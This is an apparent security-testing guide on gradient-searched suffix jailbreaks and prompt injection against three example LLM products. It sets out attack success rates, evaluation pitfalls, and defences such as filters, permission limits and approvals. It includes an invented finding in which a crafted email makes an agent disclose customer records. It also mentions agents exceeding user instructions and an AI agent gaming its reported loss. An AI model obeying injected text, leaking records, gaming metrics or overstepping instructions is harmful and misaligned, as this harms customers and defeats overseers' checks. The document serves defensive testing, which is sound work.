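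At least one human competitor succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. But this compares the combined efforts of many people with a single run of the search. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

The competition also shows how an average success rate can hide a weakness. Fewer than 1% of submissions worked against GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting, but somebody still found a successful attack, which others could then copy.

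Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous resources because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much an attacker would need to break it. For example, the search could use the filters' confidence scores, which an outsider often can't see. The researchers also checked successful attacks by hand, since an automated attacker can exploit the scoring. Against StruQ, the attacker learned to repeat the target phrase many times, which raised the score without showing a real weakness.

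The study left out systems that plan an agent's actions before it reads untrusted text, because their design would block the attacks in most of the study's scenarios. The results are strong evidence against trusting tests that use old attacks, but they don't show that every kind of defence fails.

### Other tests of the same defences

Other researchers' gradient-based attacks also broke some of the 12 defences. Yang and colleagues' method had a success rate of up to 100% on models defended with StruQ. A method in *Claudini* succeeded on all 50 prompts against the largest MetaSecAlign model, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method. These tests only required the model to print "Hacked", which is easier than making an agent misuse its tools.

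*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes another attack that reached 100% on Circuit Breakers after three changes to the attack used in the original evaluation. This attack altered the numbers that represent text inside the model. An employee typing into product B cannot do this, so the result applies to a larger set X than the product allows.

Plain-language attacks also worked in *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, where coding assistants read the code of Data Sentinel, MELON and a third defence, then wrote attacks that raised success rates by up to 50–60%. He, Wang and colleagues accept that near-zero attack success rates do not hold when attackers adapt. They attribute this partly to defences that recognise familiar attack patterns without checking whether an instruction is relevant to the user's task.

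Defences that enforce fixed rules outside the model may do better. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty et al., 2026) reports results consistent with this but does not present it as established.

### Comparing two versions of product B

A gradient search can still serve as a regression test, which checks whether a new version performs worse than the old one. The tester should keep the requests, suffix length, number of rounds, candidates per round, seeds, starting suffix and judge the same, because small changes to these settings can be mistaken for progress. In one *Claudini* run, the AI agent developing the attacks began lengthening the suffix and trying many seeds, which lowered its reported loss but did not help on new requests.

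The tester should also run a new search on each version, because an update can make old attack prompts obsolete (*Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies*, 2026).

Suppose the company updates B's model. The tester repeats the search with the original settings, sends the new suffix fifty times, and runs conversation M on both versions.

| Attack on B | Old version | New version |
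|---|---|---|
| Suffix computed for that version | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Conversation M | 28 of 50 | 27 of 50 |

The new version is much more resistant to the suffix that this search produced, but the update hasn't measurably changed how the model responds to the conversation M. The developer may have trained the model to refuse requests followed by gibberish, which would not affect a conversation in ordinary English. An employee who runs M twice on the new version still has about a 79% chance of at least one success.

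If the set of inputs includes both suffixes and conversations, W is at least the success rate of the better attack. On the old version, W was at least 79%, based on the lower end of the interval for S. On the new version, W is at least about 40%, based on M. The lower bound has fallen, but W may not have, because a better suffix could exist.

The suffix comparison also uses only one search per version, so the fifty attempts measure how reliably each suffix works but not how often the search finds a good one. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, changing only the seed cut the gradient search's success rate from 82% to 4%, a difference almost as large as the difference on B. The tester should therefore run several searches on both versions. Even if ten independent searches all failed, the chance that the next would succeed could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

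A report could state the result this way: "One GCG search per version, with 500 rounds of 512 candidates, produced a suffix that worked in 45 of 50 attempts on the old version and 5 of 50 on the new one. Conversation M worked about equally well on both. The tester tried no other attacks." It should not call the new version 80 percentage points more robust, because the test did not measure the best possible attack.

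An increase is easier to interpret. If the number of successful attacks had risen from 5 to 45 out of 50, the company would know that an attacker with this budget could now jailbreak B reliably. The old version might have had the same weakness without the search finding it, but the new version would still need attention.

The comparison is less informative for product A, because the tester has to compute suffixes on a surrogate. A lower success rate after an update might mean only that A's model has become less similar to the surrogate. Uesato and colleagues describe an image model that kept almost all its accuracy against transferred attacks but had none against worst-case inputs. A's supplier has the weights and could run the search directly on the model.

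For product C, a regression test should measure whether the agent discloses a record or sends an unauthorised email. Results from a search that only tries to make the model print a chosen phrase could improve from one version to the next while attack emails written by a person still expose customer data.

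## Remediating, accepting or recording the finding

A client can remediate a suffix finding, accept it and document the decision, or record it as evidence about the model. The choice depends mostly on what the client can change and what would happen if someone used the suffix.

The best reason to remediate is that a string can spread faster than a company can respond. While only the tester has suffix S, the client has time to plan and test a fix, but that time ends when somebody posts the string. Some fixes also protect against plain-language attacks, so they are worth making even if criminals never generate gradient-derived strings themselves.

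The case for accepting the finding is that no available fix is complete. David C argues this in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. In SQL injection, an older attack, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent this by marking the text as data, so the database never runs it. A language model doesn't separate data from instructions, because it only predicts the next token from all the text before it. He therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully fixed and that owners will have to manage the remaining risk. Filters also turn away some legitimate customers, and money spent on S can't be spent on M.

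Recording is appropriate when a result cannot harm the client through this product. The client can still use the result when choosing a model or as a baseline for the next version. Treating it as a vulnerability would add a ticket that nobody can close. But recording can become a way of accepting a risk without anyone's sign-off, so the entry should include the reason the result does no harm here.

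### What the supplier and the client control

The supplier of a closed model can retrain it to change how it responds, or add classifiers that screen requests and replies. Khachaturov and Mullins (2025), who propose a filter instead of retraining in *Adversarial Suffix Filtering*, point out that retraining must be repeated for each new model and that aggressive safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests. Microsoft's red team put the company's Phi-3 models through several rounds of attack and repair, and Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that a repair can introduce new risks.

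The client chooses the model and controls the filters, tool permissions, approval steps, rate limits and logs around it. The company that runs product B also has the weights, so it could retrain the model, but it would then have to maintain its own version.

### Filters on messages and replies

A perplexity filter blocks improbable text, so it stops most copied suffixes, but M gets through. Khachaturov and Mullins built a different kind of filter, in which one small model splits a message into sentence-like segments and a second labels each segment as normal text or part of a suffix. The software deletes the segments labelled as suffix, so the main model receives only the bare request and can refuse it.

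They trained the second model on about 419,000 suffixes and 52,000 ordinary instructions. They then attacked older models with up to 20 new suffixes per harmful request. The table gives the share of requests for which at least one suffix worked.

| Target model | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 81.1% | 1.8% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, improved attack | 93.1% | 4.0% |
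| GPT-3.5 | 92.1% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4, improved attack | 18.4% | 3.9% |

The paper's abstract gives a remaining success rate below 4%, which is wrong for GPT-3.5. In one failure on GPT-3.5, the filter removed the gibberish but left two ordinary words that were enough to jailbreak the model.

The filter needs about 1.7 GB of graphics memory. On standard tests of ordinary tasks, accuracy changed by between +0.8% and −5.1%. These tests don't measure how often the filter would delete a customer's order number or error message. The training and test suffixes came from the same family of generators, and nobody in the study searched for strings that would pass this filter. Khachaturov and Mullins acknowledge that it may miss handwritten attacks, so the client should expect it to stop S but not M.

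Even a low rate of false alarms matters when attacks are rare. Suppose product A receives 10,000 messages a day and its filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of normal ones. If one visitor a day pastes a suffix and the filter catches it, 10 of the day's 11 alarms are false. An employee who received every alarm would soon learn to ignore them.

A check on the model's replies can stop both S and M, because it detects harmful text regardless of how the visitor obtained it. It requires a second model call for every reply, which delays the answer. Khachaturov and Mullins also note that a badly tuned safety model can flag a polite refusal as harmful. A reply check is still the most useful filter for product A, where the text itself is the harm.

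### Permissions and approvals

Limiting what a model can access reduces the harm from both S and M, though it does not prevent a jailbreak. David C advises owners to assume that an attacker who controls the model has direct access to its tools. He recommends restricting the model's actions with ordinary software rules, and quotes a principle from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing text from some party should have only that party's privileges. For example, an agent reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to look up customer records, because the stranger can't.

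In ANSSI's *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026), the French and German cybersecurity agencies also recommend limiting access rights. These limits take some functions away from the client and need upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes isolating a coding agent's tools as safe but laborious, because somebody has to configure each new capability.

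An approval step lets an employee stop a harmful action whether a suffix or a conversation caused it. The French and German agencies want human supervision for critical decisions. But people tend to stop reading approval requests when they are frequent. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users approve 97% of its coding agent's permission requests. Anthropic acknowledges that most of those requests are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. It also published the figure to support an automated replacement for user approval.

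The evidence on that replacement is mixed. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that in Anthropic's own tests, the automated check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of actions that overstepped the user's instructions. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a harsher test by researchers from HKUST and ETH Zurich, which used server maintenance tasks of varying ambiguity. The system let through 115 of 142 actions it should have stopped and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones. Both tests examined agents that exceeded their instructions, so neither measures how often planted emails succeed.

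Product C should therefore ask for approval only when an action is unusual. If an employee has to approve all 300 emails the agent sends in a day, an extra recipient will not stand out. Asking only about addresses missing from the customer's record might produce three requests a day, and the employee would have a reason to read each one.

### Rate limits, logs and choice of model

A limit on messages slows S and M about equally on product A. With 16 messages a day, a visitor could paste S 16 times or run M twice, with about a 63% or 64% chance of success. A limit of five messages per conversation would stop the current version of M but not S, and the visitor could still write a shorter version of M or open several accounts. A limit hardly helps on product B, where S usually works on the first attempt.

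Logs can reveal an attack in preparation, although they don't prevent a first success. An attack that works one time in five fails four times on average before it succeeds. David C recommends recording the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls, and responding to failed calls, since an attacker will probably have to refine the attack. OWASP's *Input threats* advises storing an agent's action log where the agent cannot alter it, and watching for high rates of denied actions. If the model ignores an attempt, it makes no tool call, so the attempt will appear only in the input log.

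The choice of model can considerably change the effort an attack takes. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which every system eventually failed. The time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, and open-weight models were 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. More capable models were hardly more resistant, with capability accounting for about 10% of the variation. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. The shop behind A is mostly worried about this other content, so it should test a candidate model on that and not rely on the supplier's results for weapons.

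### One string or the whole class

Blocking the exact text of S fixes only one instance, because an attacker can run the search again, just as they can rephrase M. David C warns against lists of forbidden phrases for this reason.

Suppliers disagree with some outside researchers about how hard it is to fix a whole class of jailbreaks. Google has described such fixes as long-term work across several disciplines. AI Frontiers disputes this, arguing that some methods can block a class after a few examples. Khachaturov and Mullins' filter supports a limited version of the second view. It caught most new suffixes from generators it had seen, but it covered only one class, gibberish at the end of a message.

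How the report names the weakness determines what counts as a fix. A blocklist is enough to close a finding named "Suffix S bypasses refusals", but a finding named "Strangers can make the agent disclose records" needs a fix that also works against attacks nobody has written yet.

In Microsoft's case study, the product's owners updated the outdated video component, which removed the known flaw, and moved it to an isolated environment with no network access. The isolation still helps if someone finds another flaw in the component.

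Limiting reach has the same advantage against jailbreaks. If a filter on A caught every suffix, an attacker could switch to M and still succeed 40% of the time. But switching methods doesn't get past a rule in C's mail software that refuses outside addresses, because the rule doesn't depend on the model's input.

### When acceptance is defensible

A fix is worth its cost, on average, if

K < (q₀ − q₁) × H

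where K is the yearly cost of the fix, including lost customers, H is the cost of the harm, and q₀ and q₁ are the yearly probabilities of that harm without and with the fix. Suppose a suffix filter for A costs $5,000 a year and an embarrassing screenshot would cost the shop $40,000. The filter would have to reduce the probability of a screenshot by 12.5 percentage points to pay for itself. While M still works, blocking S hardly changes that probability.

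This calculation supports acceptance only when the impact is low and the client can estimate it. If a single success could expose every customer record, a small error in the estimated probability could cost the client more than the fix. David C says that if a system's security can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be unsuitable for it.

The acceptance should name an owner who has authority over the product and would answer for the loss. The tester can't take that role, and neither can the supplier. The owner records the reasons, the evidence and a review date, and lists events that reopen the decision early:

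- **A new tool or data source**, because the same jailbreak could then do more harm.
- **A change of model, system prompt or filter**, because the measured success rates no longer apply.
- **Publication of a working string**, because people who could not compute one can now paste it.

Without these triggers, the shop could connect its chatbot to customer orders in February and still rely on the risk acceptance it signed in January, when the chatbot could only produce text.

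### Legal limits

The EU's AI Act may limit the options for some products. *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, they must also have technical measures against adversarial examples, a term that plausibly covers both optimised suffixes and handwritten jailbreaks.

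The protections must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", so the duty is not absolute. The law firm Lewis Silkin reads this wording as an element of proportionality. A reasoned acceptance could therefore comply with the article, but an owner would struggle to defend dismissing a suffix finding only because a program found it. Nolte, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identifies shortcomings in these provisions and a gap between their legal terms and machine-learning research, so testers can't yet derive a required success rate from the law.

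The duty does not apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that a 2026 amendment moved it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education or essential services, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. As described, A, B and C probably fall outside these categories, though B could fall within them if the company began using it to screen job applicants. Data protection law already applies to C's customer records, whatever the agent's category under the AI Act.

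### Reporting to the model's supplier

The supplier can protect every product built on its model, so the client should normally pass the finding on, though this can be difficult. Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave, writing for AI Frontiers in August 2026, found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to offer any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both ran bounty programmes for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but participants had to be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes.

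Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing, and tell other affected suppliers. The channel pays nothing, and it would not cover the offensive text that S or M produces on A.

A report can also go without a substantive reply. Barton-Cooper says he sent SpaceXAI, then called xAI, a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suggest that fear of liability may discourage companies from acknowledging reports. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments, so his organisation could benefit if suppliers relied more on outside testers. Their account of which reporting channels exist is easier to check than their explanation of the companies'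 motives.

New intermediaries may help. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports to CERT/CC, which coordinates fixes between software companies. The tool depends on AI developers choosing to take part. In June, the US think tank CNAS (2026) proposed that two US government bodies receive jailbreak reports, reproduce each attack with variants, and test it on models from across the industry.

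These gaps affect the contract for a penetration test. The tester needs the client's permission to share the evidence and should check that the test complies with the supplier's usage policy. Before joining a bounty programme, the tester should check whether its non-disclosure agreement would stop them from warning another supplier or limit what the client can learn. For B, the developer can use S to improve its next release but can't repair copies already downloaded. The client therefore can't wait for a supplier's fix in any of these cases.

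### Decisions for A, B and C

For **Product A**, the shop adds a check on replies, since M works 40% of the time and the check covers both attacks. It doesn't buy a suffix filter. After a retest, the head of online sales accepts the remaining risk from S for six months, because the chatbot has no tools or private data and likely losses are small. The triggers above apply, and the shop sends both findings to its supplier. If an ordinary customer ever gets similar text without trying, the shop should reopen the decision at once, because Bullwinkel and colleagues consider accidental harm probably worse than the same output in response to an attack.

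For **Product B**, the company records S as a baseline for later versions and checks document permissions. Blocking S would protect little, because anyone can download the model and M worked in 28 of 50 runs on the old version. Recording S is enough only if the employee using the assistant could directly open every document it can open. Otherwise, the company has to fix the permissions, and neither a filter nor a firmer system prompt is an adequate substitute.

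The company should remediate the finding in Product C because a stranger can reach the agent, the records are valuable, and the company cannot reverse a disclosure. Until the fix is ready, the agent should only draft emails for an employee to send. The company can restrict the mail tool this way before anyone shows that a suffix works on C, because attack emails written by hand are enough to justify the restriction.

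### A model finding for product C

S targets the wrong result for C, so a finding about C needs a new string and a new test. Suppose C's supplier also publishes a smaller open-weight model. Before restricting the agent, the company asks the tester to compare a computed string with a handwritten email. The tester creates a fictitious customer record and tries to make the agent send it to an outside address. The new string, S2, comes from the same search method as S but targets this action. The results below are invented.

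| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Strangers can make the email agent disclose customer records |
| System | Live product C with its usual filters and tools; model version and test dates recorded |
| Access assumed | The attacker can send email and download the supplier's smaller model, but has no login and no access to C's weights |
| Origin of S2 | GCG on the smaller model, 500 rounds of 512 candidates; the first three searches produced strings that failed on C, and the fourth produced S2 |
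| Trials | Email with S2: 11 of 50 succeeded (22%, interval 13% to 35%). Same email without S2: 0 of 50 (0% to 7%) |
| Equivalent plain-language result | One handwritten email, sent fifty times: 19 succeeded (38%, interval 26% to 52%) |
| Impact shown | The agent sent the invented customer's full record to the tester in the company's name. Its configuration gives it access to all customer records |
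| Severity | CVSS 3.1 base score 9.1, Critical: AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N/S:U/C:H/I:H/A:N. With AC:H, 7.4, High |
| Likelihood | High for the weakness, because a handwritten email works and the records are worth money. Low for S2 alone while that remains true |
| Recommendation | Allow mail only to the address in the customer's record. Alternatively, require approval for any other address |
| Remaining risk | The agent could still send a customer incorrect or offensive text |
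| Retest | Call the mail tool directly with an outside address; it must refuse every time. Then try reworded emails and strings from new searches |

The table gives two severity scores because attack complexity is disputed. The handwritten email needs no search, which favours the higher score. The test shows that an attacker can get the records without computing anything, but it doesn't establish that the handwritten email works more often than S2, because the two success intervals overlap.

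The recommended rule also works if an attacker forges a customer's address, because the reply goes to the real customer. Calling the tool directly is the most important part of the retest, because it shows whether the software blocks the call even when the model has followed the attacker's instructions. Fifty failed attack emails would still be consistent with a success rate of up to 7%.

Existing guidance supports most of this format. Microsoft's red team describes each attack by the system, the actor, the techniques, the weakness and the impact. Its format has no field for the number of trials, but the team sent each prompt fifty times in its study of gender bias in images. The team leaves mitigations to the product's developers, whereas under OWASP's reporting guide the tester should recommend a fix. An outside tester should follow OWASP on this point, because the client may have no specialists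 of its own.

In July 2026, CREST, a non-profit that accredits security testers, listed a standard for testing AI systems as still to come. Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers* reports its launch. The standard covers the whole system, including data sources, tools and anything the model's output affects, and assesses whether testers have evidence for their conclusions. It therefore favours findings from trials of the live product over findings from the model alone. The Cloud Security Alliance also asks application providers to document the method and preserve the evidence.

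The exact text of S2 and the handwritten email belongs in a restricted file, not in the main report, which many people may read. The engineers who repair C and the tester who repeats the trials need the text, but the manager who approves the budget doesn't.
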